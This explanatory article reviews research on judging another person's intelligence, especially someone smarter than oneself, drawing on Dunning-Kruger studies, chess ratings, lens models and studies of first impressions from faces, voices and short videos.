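# Judging whether someone is much smarter than you

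## What is being judged

People judge one another's intelligence all the time, and these judgements often affect decisions such as whom to hire or believe. Judging is harder when the other person may be smarter, because the judge may be unable to check their reasoning. Psychologists have studied such judgements with video clips and intelligence tests. Philosophers have studied a related problem, how a layperson can choose between rival experts.

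In a typical case, a stranger at a dinner spends twenty minutes explaining a new theory of consciousness. One listener knows most of the words but cannot follow the argument. On the way home, two friends whose opinion the listener usually trusts say that the stranger is a genius. The listener is the judge, and has to decide whether the stranger, the target, is much smarter than the listener.

The word "genius" could refer to general intelligence, expertise, eloquence, or being right about consciousness. These qualities are easy to confuse because people who have one often have some of the others, but each can also occur alone.

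### Intelligence, expertise, eloquence and being right

General intelligence is the broad ability to reason, plan, think abstractly and learn quickly. A shy fifteen-year-old who scores near the top on reasoning tests has plenty of it. But if they have never studied chemistry, they may well mumble a wrong answer when a teacher asks why copper roofs turn green.

Expertise is narrower than intelligence. In *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019) treat it as a person's objective level of performance in one field, and they warn that reputation does not guarantee it. People with ordinary IQ scores can be highly expert. In two brain-imaging studies they review, small groups of elite players of the board game Go had an average IQ of about 93, roughly eight points below the comparison groups, though the players also had about a year less schooling. In another study,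 fourteen experts at predicting horse races averaged 101 and sixteen non-experts averaged 99. A later reanalysis, however, found that the racing experts with higher IQs tended to do better on a key measure of skill at the task, though neither finding is firm with only fourteen experts.

Eloquence is skill in speaking. An actor who has memorized a physics lecture can deliver it better than most physicists and still be unable to answer questions about it. Delivery alone can shift a judge's opinion. In the experiments in *The Sound of Intellect*, employers and recruiters rated job candidates as more intelligent when they heard the candidates' pitches than when they read them.

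A person can be right about the question at hand without any of this. Someone who bets on a horse because they like its name will sometimes win. Equally, the dinner guest could be extremely intelligent, know the literature on consciousness thoroughly, speak beautifully and still have a false theory.

### The IQ scale

Researchers normally check a judge's opinion against measured intelligence, a score on tests of reasoning, vocabulary and similar abilities. Test makers put these scores on the IQ scale, setting the average for people of the same age at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. Scores follow a bell-shaped curve called the normal distribution, so about 68% of people score within one standard deviation of the average, between 85 and 115. The curve also determines how rare high scores are.

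| IQ above | Standard deviations above average | How many people |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | about 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | about 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | about 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | about 1 in 32,000 |

A school of 1,500 ordinary pupils would have about 34 with IQs above 130 and two above 145. A publisher who calibrates a test on 2,000 people will find only about three who score above 145, so a score of 160 depends more on the assumed bell curve than on comparison with real people.

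### Accuracy as a correlation

In most of the research, judges rate the intelligence of a number of targets, the targets take an intelligence test, and accuracy is the correlation between the ratings and the scores. A correlation, written *r*, is 0 when the two have no straight-line relation and 1 when they agree perfectly.

In one study from *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive* (Driebe, Sidari and colleagues, 2021), sixteen women watched short clips of 88 men and rated their intelligence. The women's pooled ratings correlated .34 with the men's test results. In a second study, 763 students met on three-minute speed dates, and their pooled ratings correlated only .12 with scores on a vocabulary test.

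*Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* sets out a common convention in which a correlation of .10 is small, .30 is medium and .50 is large. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so .34 corresponds to about 12%. Accuracy can also be expressed as how often a judge would correctly pick the more intelligent of two randomly chosen targets. Guessing would be right 50 times in 100. If ratings and scores both follow the normal curve, a judge with an accuracy of .34 would be right about 61 times, and one with an accuracy of .12 about 54 times.

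By the same measure, intelligence and expertise are only loosely related. Hambrick and colleagues cite 19 studies of chess in which cognitive ability correlated .22 on average with skill. *Bright people know more about wine* reports a correlation of .31 between IQ and knowledge of wine among about 500 adults, few of whom had ever worked in the trade. IQ correlates about as strongly with the pooled impression of sixteen strangers who have watched the person on video.

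A correlation measures only whether ratings rise and fall with the scores, so a judge who overrates everybody by twenty points can still have a perfect one. It also describes the whole range of targets at once. Among 88 people from the general population, about two would have an IQ above 130 and most likely none above 145, so we can learn very little from a study of that size about how judges rate the exceptionally able.

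### How a judge works from cues

A judge infers intelligence from cues, such as vocabulary, posture or a quick reply, because nobody can see it directly. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model describes this process. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, defines the model's three parts as correlations. The first is between a cue and the truth, and the cue is valid if this correlation is clearly above or below zero. The second is between the cue and the judgement, and it shows how heavily the judge relies on the cue. The third is between the judgement and the truth, and it measures the judge's accuracy.

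In the simplest case, a judge's accuracy is the product of two correlations. Suppose vocabulary correlates .5 with measured intelligence, a judge's ratings correlate .6 with vocabulary, and the judge has no other information. The judge's accuracy is then .5 × .6 = .3. A better cue or closer attention to vocabulary would raise it.

A judge who uses several cues also has to weight them sensibly. Gifford and Reynolds (2001), in *The Sounds and Sights of Intelligence*, related 13 cues in targets' speech and appearance to the targets' measured intelligence. Five of the cues accounted for nearly half the variation. A judge who noticed those five and weighted them properly could reach an accuracy of about .7, roughly twice what the women watching the video clips managed. The true limit is probably somewhat lower, because weights that suit one group of targets fit the next group less well. Additional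 cues can even reduce accuracy. Judges who only heard the targets were more accurate than judges who also saw them.

Judges sometimes rely on cues that carry no information about intelligence. Driebe and colleagues note that Gifford and Reynolds found that fluent speakers seemed more intelligent but did not score higher. Other cues are valid but can also be produced on purpose. *Appearing smart* (2007) compared people who were trying to seem intelligent with people who were not. Those who looked at the other person while speaking tended to have higher IQs and were rated as more intelligent, and people could do this deliberately. Even so, judges assessed the IQ of people who were trying to seem intelligent more accurately than that of the others.

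Judges also differ in which cues they use. *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which 198 people rated the intelligence of speakers in 50 one-minute videos. The more accurate judges relied on how clearly the speakers articulated, what they said and the vocabulary they used. Most people seem to know that content matters. In *An investigation of self-rated cues believed to influence the judgment of intelligence*, 467 Britons rated the importance of 29 possible cues, and knowledge ranked highest. Relying on knowledge is reasonable up to a point, but it can lead a judge to mistake expertise for intelligence.

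*Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence* (Bratko, Pocrnić and Butković, 2020) mentions a related account in which accuracy depends on whether cues are available, whether the judge detects them and whether the judge uses them. At the dinner, the process fails at detection because the listener cannot tell how good the theory is, though that is the most informative cue available. The listener is left with the stranger's manner and vocabulary, and the two friends' enthusiasm.

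### Two ways to be wrong

A judge who has to say yes or no can err by admiring someone who is less able than they appear or by dismissing someone with real talent. The distinction between these errors comes from signal detection theory, the study of how observers tell a meaningful pattern from noise. *Consensus enables accurate social judgments* (Bjornsdottir et al., 2021) includes the theory among the frameworks for research on how people judge one another.

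Both errors are common at realistic levels of accuracy. Suppose a judge whose accuracy is .3 assesses 10,000 people, of whom about 228 have an IQ above 130. If the judge declares the 228 most impressive people brilliant, only about 20 of them will be above 130, again assuming that impressions and scores follow the normal curve. The judge will have overrated about 208 people and overlooked about 208 others who are above 130.

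Suppose the judge now accepts everyone in the top 16% of impressions, about 1,590 people. The number of real talents among them rises from 20 to about 87, but the number of mistaken admirations rises from 208 to about 1,500. A stricter judge would make fewer mistaken admirations but miss more real talents. As long as accuracy stays at .3, the judge can reduce one error only by increasing the other, and the sensible balance depends on how much harm each does. A teacher looking for pupils to invite to a free mathematics club can accept many mistaken admirations, but an investor about to hand over their savings can't.

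### Smarter, and how much smarter

A judge may be able to tell that someone is smarter than the judge, but not how much smarter. Recognizing that someone is smarter requires comparing them with oneself, while judging how much smarter requires telling apart levels that are all above one's own. A beginner at chess who loses quickly to both a decent club player and the world champion learns that both are better, but may not be able to tell from the games which one is the champion.

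The difference matters because higher IQs quickly become much rarer. About 1 person in 21 has an IQ above 125, and about 1 in 2,300 has one above 150. A judge with an IQ of 110 might see both simply as very clever, although the second is more than a hundred times rarer. Some writers argue that judges can't see differences in intelligence above their own level, but whether this is true is a separate question from how accurately they judge intelligence across the ordinary range.

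Even without any such limit, a judge with modest accuracy should estimate only a modest gap. For example, a target might impress the judge more than 98% of people do, which is two standard deviations above the average impression. If the judge's accuracy is .3, the best estimate of the target's IQ is only .3 × 2 = .6 standard deviations above average, or 109. The target's IQ may well be much higher, but the impression alone is not enough evidence to call them a genius.

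### When only the claim matters

Someone who only wants to know whether a particular statement is true can examine the statement without judging how smart the speaker is. But someone choosing a business partner has to assess the person, because the partner will face problems that nobody can foresee.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, gives the reasoning in terms of probability. A famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, with no explanation. It makes sense to believe the geologist more readily. Now suppose both present full technical cases, equally good, and the references check out. The geologist's standing should then count for very little. In an idealised form,

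P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument),

where P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and the arguments persuade the expert. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist, and a judge who already has the arguments learns almost nothing more from it. Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs only at night. Anyone who knows that the sprinkler is on gains nothing, in estimating whether the pavement is slippery, from hearing that it is dark.

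The equation holds only approximately in practice. Yudkowsky concedes that an expert is more likely to know of counter-evidence that the argument leaves out, and that some steps require a feel for the subject that takes decades to acquire. One reader objected that people rarely publish their full case, and often publish only a small part of what convinced them.

The more serious restriction is that the judge must be able to understand the argument. Otherwise the technical details are, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "just impressive noises", and the judge can believe them only by trusting the speaker. Another reader, writing seventeen years after the essay appeared, thought that audiences often misjudge whether they have understood. In this reader's view, popular cranks tend to explain themselves better than experts do, and their listeners believe they have followed a technical argument when they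 have missed the one flaw that invalidates it. The dinner guest, by contrast, is aware of not having understood the theory of consciousness.

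## Whether a judge can see above their own level

A judge can follow every word of an explanation and still reach the wrong verdict. Suppose someone says that £100 invested at 5% a year, with the interest added each year, will grow to about £265 in twenty years. A judge who assumes a flat £5 of interest a year expects £200, and may conclude that the other person can't do sums. *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) uses this interest question as an example. People who apply the flat rule tend to be quite confident, while people without a firm theory are more aware that they don't know.

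*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) argues that the skills needed to produce a right answer are often the same skills needed to recognize one. A person who doesn't know that a sentence is ungrammatical will write it, and will also miss the error in somebody else's essay. The paper became famous for finding that poor performers often have little idea how poor they are, which is now called the Dunning–Kruger effect. But the argument applies just as much to judging others.

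If judging any kind of skill required having that skill, judges could recognize ability only up to about their own level. They could identify people who know less by seeing their mistakes, but answers better than their own would look like errors. In a severe version of this claim, a judge can't tell that someone is smarter at all. In a milder version, the judge can tell that someone is smarter but not by how much, because everyone far enough above the judge looks alike.

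### Grading other people's grammar

Kruger and Dunning tested the argument on 84 Cornell University students, who took a 20-question grammar test. In each question, part of a sentence was underlined, and the student either marked it correct or chose one of four rewordings. The average score was 13.3.

Four to six weeks later, Kruger and Dunning brought back the 17 students in the bottom quarter, who had averaged 9.2, and the 19 in the top quarter, who had averaged 16.4. Each student received five classmates' completed tests and estimated how many answers each classmate got right. The students knew that the five tests had the same average and spread as the whole class.

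For each student, Kruger and Dunning correlated the five estimates with the five true scores. The correlation averaged .37 among the weak students and .66 among the strong ones. The weak students' estimates were off by about 3.5 questions per test, and the strong students' by about 1.8.

The students then looked at their own tests again and reassessed themselves. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) reports that before the grading, the strong students thought they had done better than 69.5% of the class on the test. Afterwards they raised their estimate to 79.7%, which was closer to the true figure of about 89%. The weak students raised theirs from 60.5% to 65.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance, although they had beaten only about 10% of the class.

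Kruger and Dunning argue that the strong students had assumed their classmates found the questions as easy as they did, and found out otherwise through the grading. The weak students saw better answers than their own but learned nothing from them. Dunning cites a similar result with medical students who watched videos of other students interviewing patients. The best interviewers raised their opinion of themselves, in line with their supervisors' views, and the worst did not change theirs.

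The grammar study is small. Each correlation comes from only five tests, and the difference between the two groups is barely statistically significant. The groups also faced different tasks, because the class average was well above the weak students' own scores and well below the strong students'. The weak students were therefore mostly grading work better than their own, while the strong students were mostly grading worse work. The weak students may have done worse because they knew less grammar in general or because better work is harder to grade. The study can't separate these explanations, and neither is encouraging for someone who has to judge a person smarter than themselves.

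Still, a correlation of .37 means that the weak students could tell better tests from worse ones to some extent, although most of the tests were better than their own. Kruger and Dunning also repeat a joke by the psychologist Richard Nisbett about a colleague, Amos Tversky, that the sooner you realized Tversky was smarter than you, the smarter you had to be. The joke depends on people realizing, sooner or later, that Tversky was smarter than they were.

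Training can also raise this kind of ceiling. In another of the 1999 studies, 140 students took a logic test in which they chose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Half then spent about ten minutes on a lesson in testing such rules, and the rest did an unrelated task. The lesson helped the poor performers see how badly they had done. They were judging their own answers, but the lesson should also help them mark someone else's.

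### The perfect scorer

In later work, Dunning looked separately at how people graded the very best tests, which he and Kruger had not done. He described this work in *Q&A*, an interview for the business website SmartPlanet. People took a logical reasoning test, then looked at other students' completed tests, which ranged from terrible to perfect, and estimated how many answers each student had got right.

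The judges could spot poor performers, such as a student with 4 answers right out of 20. But they thought that a student with all 20 right had got only 12 or 13, so the best performer looked average. They also agreed about who was worst but not about who was best. Dunning offered them up to $50 for correct estimates, but their accuracy did not improve.

The payments did not help, which suggests that the judges were not simply careless. Dunning's 2011 chapter reports a similar result for self-assessment. Students could earn $100 by estimating their own score exactly, but the offer made them no more accurate, and nobody won the money.

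The grammar study is firmer evidence than the figures of 12 and 13 because its design and statistics are published, although its result is less dramatic. Dunning gave those figures in conversation, without saying how many people took part or how much their estimates varied. *On Identifying Human Capital* (Dunning, 2015), a review of research on judging expertise, concludes more generally that most people fail to recognize genius in others because their own expertise is flawed. Dunning's list of publications, *Vita* (Dunning, 2025), includes a paper on how flawed expertise prevents people from recognizing superior skill among their peers. Its title begins *The Cassandra quandary*, and it was still in preparation in August 2025.

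"Genius" also overstates what a perfect score on a logic test for students shows. Dunning's own example of overlooked genius is the film *Vertigo*, which flopped when it came out and topped a British Film Institute poll about fifty years later. That example shows slow recognition, and it concerns taste, where there are no agreed correct answers. Dunning acknowledges that nobody knows how much genius is never recognized.

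He also thinks that other people usually judge our abilities better than we do, and *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) is about this greater insight into others. The failure he describes therefore applies only to judging people at the top of the ability range. A manager may see an employee's weaknesses more clearly than the employee does and still not notice that another employee is exceptional.

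### How a perfect score can look average

Dunning's explanation is that a judge will think a right answer is wrong if it differs from their own. Suppose a judge gets 13 questions right on a 20-question test with five options per question, then marks other people's tests by counting an answer as right whenever it matches their own.

A perfect scorer agrees with the judge on the 13 questions that the judge got right and disagrees on the other 7. The judge therefore gives the perfect scorer 13 out of 20, close to what Dunning's judges gave.

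Someone who guesses every answer would get a true score of 4 on average. The guesser picks the same answer as the judge one time in five, which gives an average of 2.6 matches on the 13 questions the judge got right and 1.4 on the 7 the judge got wrong. The judge counts all 4 matches as correct and so arrives at the right score, even though 1.4 of them are shared mistakes.

A better or worse judge would also give the guesser about 4. But the perfect scorer would get 8 from a judge who scored 8, and 17 from one who scored 17. Judges who mark this way agree about the worst test and disagree about the best one, as Dunning said his judges did.

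For targets in between, suppose that a target gets a share *q* of the questions right and that their mistakes fall evenly on the four wrong options. The judge who scored 13 will on average count

13*q* + 7(1 − *q*)/4

answers as right. A target who really scored 16 gets about 11. The judge has squeezed the four-point gap between 16 and 20 into about two points, but still ranks the perfect scorer first. So a judge can greatly underrate the best person in a group and still pick them out.

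The judge will have more trouble comparing that person with themselves. Marked this way, the judge's own test is perfect, because every answer matches. Someone who made the same seven mistakes would also get a perfect score, and would rank above the person who got everything right. This could easily happen when a mistake is common. For example, two people who both use the flat rule for interest and expect £200 will each think the other is good with money.

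The example describes a judge who trusts all of their answers equally. Real judges are less rigid, because someone who knows they guessed won't be sure that a different answer is wrong. The example is therefore most realistic for wrong answers that the judge feels sure of.

### When the target explains

The judge in the example sees only answers, but someone who claims that £100 will grow to £265 can also explain why. After one year the account holds £105. In the second year the bank pays 5% on the whole £105, so the balance is £110.25 rather than £110, and the gap widens every year. A judge who would never have thought of this can follow it in a minute and see that £200 was wrong.

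If explanations like this correct half of the judge's seven mistakes, the judge will credit the perfect scorer with 16 or 17 right answers instead of 13. If they correct all seven, the judge will give the full 20. The judge only has to recognize the right answers once someone explains them, not find them alone. How well this works depends on the subject, since some answers are much easier to check than to find.

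In a Nautilus interview, *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), Dunning says people should worry most about this kind of error where performing and judging overlap. In logic they are practically the same skill, but in sport they aren't. Dunning knows he is a terrible golfer because his ball goes into the trees. He also thought he was a pretty good cellist until he heard a recording by Jacqueline du Pré. He couldn't play like her, but he could hear that she was far better, which would be impossible if people could never recognize ability above their own.

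Signs of intelligence also vary in how much skill a judge needs to recognize them. A judge who couldn't do the same can still see that someone learned a new card game in five minutes and then beat everyone at the table. A new theory of consciousness is more like the logic test, because a listener needs much of the theorist's skill to find its flaws.

Explanations can also mislead. Suppose the person who happens to share none of the judge's right answers is persuasive, and talks the judge into accepting several wrong ones. Their apparent score rises just as the perfect scorer's did. *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026) describes an experiment suggesting that judges who know little are especially vulnerable to this. One group of people read that pure alcohol contains more calories than fat, another read the reverse, and each group said whether its statement was true.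 If 70% accept the first statement, only 30% should accept the second, so the average should be 50%. For most such pairs the average was well above that, so people leaned towards believing whatever they read. Those who knew more science were somewhat better at recognizing true statements, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones.

A weak judge who holds a firm but mistaken view will therefore underrate a person who contradicts it, while one who has no view may believe whatever they hear and overrate the speaker. The person listening to the stranger at dinner has no theory of consciousness to compare with the stranger's, so they are more likely to overrate the stranger than to underrate them.

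Expertise doesn't remove the first danger. Dunning says in the Nautilus interview that experts are better than novices at knowing when they are right, but more confident than novices when they are wrong. A distinguished professor who judges most students very well may badly misjudge the one who has found the professor's mistake.

### How much is statistics?

Part of the perfect-scorer result would appear even if judges could see above their own level. Nobody can overestimate a score of 20 out of 20, so any random errors judges make will pull their average guess below 20.

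This explains why the estimates were too low, but it doesn't easily explain why they were seven or eight points too low on average. It also doesn't fit what Dunning says about the poor performers. A score of 4 has sixteen points of room above it and only four below, so careless guesses should have made the weak student look better than they were. If the judges had learned nothing from the tests and guessed that everyone was average, the student with 4 would have looked average too. Counting matches explains both results. A fairer test would use a student with 16 right, whom judges could overrate as well as underrate, and would compare each judge's estimate with that judge's own score. If judges count matches, the better judges should give that student higher marks.

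Critics have raised a broader statistical objection to the Dunning–Kruger effect. In Kruger and Dunning's first study of logic, the bottom quarter got 9.6 questions right out of 20 and guessed that they had got 14.2. The top quarter got 16.9 right and guessed 14.0. An article in Scientific American notes that both groups guessed about 14 and concludes that neither did a terrible job. If everyone guesses about 14, low scorers have to overestimate and high scorers underestimate. The same thing, which statisticians call regression to the mean, happens more mildly whenever people's guesses are only loosely related to their scores.

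McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, accept that the pattern is real and strong but think regression produces nearly all of it. They also criticize studies that use the same test to sort people by ability and to check their self-estimates. A capable student having a bad day then lands in the bottom group, and their sensible estimate of their own ability looks inflated.

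In his 2022 reply, Dunning cites a study that avoided this problem. The researchers sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses, then compared their estimated exam scores with their actual ones. The effect was somewhat smaller but still present. He also cites a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation. Thirty-six failed the exercise, but only three of them realized it at the time, and only 17 did after watching themselves on video.

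Both sides also appeal to two studies, each with more than 3,500 people. The researchers compared mathematical models of how people estimate their scores on logic and grammar tests. The model that fit best included the assumption that poor performers were worse at telling whether their answers were right, which Dunning takes as support. McIntosh and Della Sala reply that the assumption improved the fit only slightly. When the researchers plotted the results by quarters of ability, as Kruger and Dunning had, the models with and without the assumption looked the same.

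Little of this affects the grammar grading. Kruger and Dunning grouped students by how they scored on the test themselves, but measured how well they graded other people's tests. A capable student who fell into the bottom group because of a bad day would still have graded well, narrowing the difference between the groups. McIntosh and Della Sala themselves expect that the poorest performers may often be the least able to tell their successes from their failures, though they add that this wouldn't make them overconfident. Research on first impressions also finds that brighter judges tend to be more accurate.

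In the Nautilus interview, Dunning also replies to critics who used statistics to separate the ability to judge a performance from the ability to produce one. They found that high performers were then no better at judging than low performers. Dunning answers that high performers were better before the separation, because the same knowledge helped them with both tasks, and that nobody can separate the two in real life. Whether or not this answer saves his account of self-assessment, it is right for someone choosing a judge. An employer who needs to know whether a programmer's work is good should ask someone who knows programming, even if that person has no special talent for judging.

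### How much better?

Chess is a good place to study the milder version of the ceiling, because players have ratings that predict results. The difference between two players' Elo ratings, as Patton and Dunning explain, forecasts how likely the higher-rated player is to win. In the usual formula, and ignoring draws, a player who is *d* points stronger wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

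A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss, a lead of 800 means a hundred, and a lead of 1,200 means a thousand.

| Opponent stronger by | Chance that you lose one game | Chance that you lose ten in a row | Chance that you lose a hundred in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 0.909 | 0.39 | 0.00007 |
| 800 points | 0.990 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 1,200 points | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A chess club player rated 1,400 who loses ten games in a row to a stranger can be nearly certain that the stranger is better, but not of how much better. If the player began by thinking that the stranger was equally likely to be rated 1,800 (a strong amateur) or 2,200 (roughly a master), the ten losses raise the probability of 2,200 only from 50% to about 70%.

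A hundred losses in a row would settle whether the opponent is the amateur or the master, since they are about 5,000 times more likely against the master. But the player still couldn't tell the master from a grandmaster rated 2,600. If those two were equally likely at the start, a hundred losses would raise the probability that the opponent is the grandmaster to only about 71%. The player would need about a thousand games to separate them as clearly as a hundred games separated the amateur from the master.

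Kakkar gives a more extreme case in *The Dunning Kruger Effect*. A younger cousin once beat Kakkar at chess in three moves, and Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, could hardly have won much faster.

A losing player's ability to judge stronger opponents therefore declines gradually. The player can see that both opponents are stronger, so the severe version of the claim is false here. But the player can't tell apart people who are all far above without much more evidence, about ten times as much for each further step up. Conversation has a similar limit. If two people both answer every question a judge can think of, the judge has no grounds for preferring either, even if one could have answered much harder questions.

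Chess players can get past this limit without improving. They can ask for a handicap. A player who loses even when the opponent starts without a queen learns more about that opponent's strength than ten ordinary losses would have taught. They can also have the two stronger players face each other. If one is 400 points better, that player will win at least six games of a ten-game match about 999 times in 1,000, again ignoring draws, so a weaker player can identify the better one by counting wins.

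Losing also corrects overconfidence in a way that marking tests doesn't. Patton and Dunning describe a study in which chess players thought their ratings understated their true ability, by as much as 180 points on average. A player who is wrong by 180 points will see an opponent 400 points stronger as only 220 points stronger, and will expect to win about two games in ten. Since that player would put the chance of ten straight losses at only about 8%, losing all ten would be a surprise and might make them reconsider their ability. The weak students in the grammar study had no such surprise, because they weren't told that the answers they were marking as wrong were right.

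### Looking up

The programmer and investor Paul Graham described a similar ceiling in the essay *Beating the Averages* (2001). Graham imagines a programmer who uses a middling language named Blub. This programmer can easily tell that some languages are weaker than Blub, because they lack features that Blub has. But more powerful languages look about as powerful as Blub, with some odd extras that nobody needs, because the programmer thinks in Blub. Graham concludes that only people who understand the most powerful language can see all the differences in power.

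The Blub programmer thinks the better language has nothing important to offer, but not that it is bad. This is a different mistake from marking a right answer wrong. Someone might make the same mistake about an unusually intelligent colleague and see them as a normal person with some eccentric habits.

The weakness of Graham's argument is that anyone can use it. A person who prefers an obscure language for no good reason, or who holds a worthless theory of consciousness, can tell all critics that they are failing to recognize something better than what they know. The argument also assumes that languages can be ranked on a single scale, when one may be better for websites and another for controlling a robot. Graham's better evidence is a result that outsiders could observe. He used the language Lisp to build an online-shop business, and says the company could sometimes copy a competitor's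 new feature within a day or two.

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea of levels to people in two essays from 2008. In *Competent Elites*, he recalls that he had expected investors and chief executives to be fools in suits. When he met some at a private gathering, he found them strikingly intelligent, and quick and sensible in conversation. He may well have been right. But he knew they were successful, and he judged them largely by their talk, without any test. We therefore can't tell how much of the impression they made on this one clever observer came from confidence and practice at speaking.

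*The Level Above Mine* is more cautious about what such impressions mean. Yudkowsky describes reading a book on probability by the physicist Edwin Jaynes and sensing from the mathematics that Jaynes was formidable. He also asked a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, whether he knew anyone who seemed substantially more naturally intelligent than Yudkowsky. Herreshoff named the mathematician John Conway, whom he had met at a summer mathematics camp, and began to explain a problem they had worked on together.

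Yudkowsky wasn't sure what to make of this. Conway might have seemed more intelligent because he knew his subjects better than Yudkowsky knew anything Herreshoff had seen him work on. Conway's mind might have been especially suited to mathematics and less suited to artificial intelligence research. Or Conway might have been smarter in every way. Herreshoff couldn't tell which of these was true from working on a mathematical problem with Conway. He would have learned more by watching both men start on a subject new to them.

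## How accurate first impressions are

Most people judging someone's intelligence have only a face, a voice and a few minutes of talk to go on. They rarely get to work on a mathematical problem with the person, as Herreshoff did with Conway. Psychologists have studied for more than a century how much faces, voices and short conversations reveal about intelligence. In 1921, the *Journal of Applied Psychology* published an article on estimating intelligence from printed photographs.

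Researchers measure accuracy in two ways. Some calculate each judge's accuracy separately and average the results, which shows how well a typical judge does. Others average all the judges' ratings of each target and then compare these pooled ratings with the test scores. Pooled ratings usually look more accurate because the judges' individual errors partly cancel out. In Driebe and colleagues' study of 88 men on video, the pooled ratings correlated .34 with the test scores, but an individual woman's ratings correlated only about .22. The lower figure is the relevant one for a person forming their own opinion of a stranger at a dinner.

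### Faces

Kleisner, Chvátalová and Flegr (2014), in *Perceived Intelligence Is Associated with Measured Intelligence in Men but Not Women*, photographed 40 male and 40 female biology students in Prague. The students kept a neutral expression and wore no make-up or jewellery. They also took an intelligence test that lasted more than two hours. Eighty-five strangers then rated the photographs for intelligence, and another 75 rated them for attractiveness.

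Pooled intelligence ratings rose with IQ for the men but had no detectable relation to IQ for the women. Attractiveness may have distorted the ratings, because people tend to credit good-looking strangers with other good qualities, a bias psychologists call the halo effect. For the women's photographs, ratings of intelligence and attractiveness correlated .90, although different people made them, compared with .50 for the men's. Attractiveness had no reliable relation to IQ in either sex.

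The difference between men and women is less certain than the paper's title suggests. After allowing for attractiveness, the average accuracy of a single judge was .061 for men's faces and .023 for women's. With only 40 faces of each sex, that gap could well be due to chance. Both figures are also tiny. A judge with an accuracy of .061 would pick the more intelligent of two men about 52 times in 100.

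Kleisner and colleagues also measured the shape of each face. The judges largely agreed on which faces looked intelligent, favouring long ones with a large nose, widely spaced eyes, a pointed chin and slightly upturned corners of the mouth. None of these features was related to measured intelligence. If the men's photographs did contain some information about intelligence, it must have been in something other than face shape, perhaps the gaze or the skin.

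Other studies of faces have found somewhat higher accuracy. Carney, Colvin and Hall's *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions* cites a review of published research in which single judges averaged .19.

Average accuracy can hide large differences between judges. *Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces* (Olderbak, Bader and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about whether people can recognize psychopaths, but its judges also rated intelligence. In one experiment, 89 American adults rated photographs of 30 men who had taken a short test of reasoning with patterns. The judges' accuracy averaged .13 and ranged from −.44 to .46. In the other, 126 students in Sydney rated 12 men, each shown in seven photographs with different expressions. Their accuracy averaged .06 and ranged from −.61 to .63. The worst judges tended to rate the less able men as more intelligent, and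 the best were more accurate than most people are with video and sound.

Luck can explain these ranges, so they don't show that some people have a gift for reading faces. Someone who guesses at random about 30 faces will get a correlation above .36 or below −.36 about one time in 20. With 12 faces, the cutoffs are .58 and −.58. If all 89 judges in the first experiment had had the same true accuracy of .13, luck alone would have spread their results from about −.33 to .54. For the second experiment, the same calculation gives a range from about −.66 to .73, which is wider than the one Olderbak and colleagues found. A person who remembers being right about a few strangers' faces has even less reason to believe in such a gift.

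### Voices and short videos

People judge a stranger's intelligence more accurately when they can hear the person. Kleisner and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Borkenau and Liebler in which strangers' ratings correlated .38 with measured intelligence when the strangers watched a film with sound, but had no reliable relation to measured intelligence when the film was silent. Similarly, Gifford and Reynolds found that people who only heard the person they were judging were more accurate than those who also saw the person.

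In a much larger study, *Thin slices of behavior as cues of personality and intelligence*, Borkenau, Mauer and colleagues (2004) filmed 600 people in 15 short episodes each, which included introducing themselves, telling a joke, solving a logical problem and telling a dramatic story. Strangers' impressions from these "thin slices", or brief excerpts of behaviour, strongly predicted the intelligence test scores of the people filmed. The way someone read short sentences was a particularly good cue.

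Reading aloud can give clues to a person's intelligence even when someone else wrote the sentences, because reading an unfamiliar sentence well requires recognizing the words and seeing where the sentence is going before reaching the end. Driebe and colleagues built on this result when they filmed their 88 men each reading five newspaper headlines aloud. They chose headlines with foreign words or complicated content, such as one about an American diocese bankrupted by compensation payments.

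Whether researchers asked people to read aloud or converse may also help explain a conflict in the research on fluency. Gifford and Reynolds found that fluent speakers did not score higher on intelligence tests, but Kleisner and colleagues cite a correlation of .53 between measured intelligence and ratings of fluent speech. Fluent reading shows that a person can follow a difficult text, while fluent conversation may show only that they are confident or have told the story before.

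Murphy, Hall and Colvin (2003) studied one-minute excerpts of ordinary social interaction and found behaviours that correlated with both people's measured intelligence and judges' impressions of it. Murphy's later experiment *Appearing smart* identified looking at the other person while speaking as one such behaviour.

Humour doesn't seem to be a valid cue to intelligence, although judges treat it as one. Driebe and colleagues gave each man five minutes to prepare and 30 seconds to make the experimenter laugh. The women thought the funnier men were more intelligent, but the correlation between funniness and measured intelligence was −.14, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of that size. The speed dates gave the same result.

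### More time

Carney and colleagues tested whether a longer look at someone gives a more accurate impression. They used films of students who had just met and were talking for five minutes about whatever they liked. They chose 30 of these students as targets and gave them a 12-minute intelligence test. Then 334 other people each watched ten targets and rated their intelligence and personality. Depending on the group, they saw 5, 20, 45 or 60 seconds of each target, or the whole conversation.

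| Length of film | Accuracy for intelligence | Accuracy for extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | .24 | .22 |
| 20 seconds | .20 | .41 |
| 45 seconds | .22 | .46 |
| 60 seconds | .24 | .52 |
| 5 minutes | .21 | .55 |

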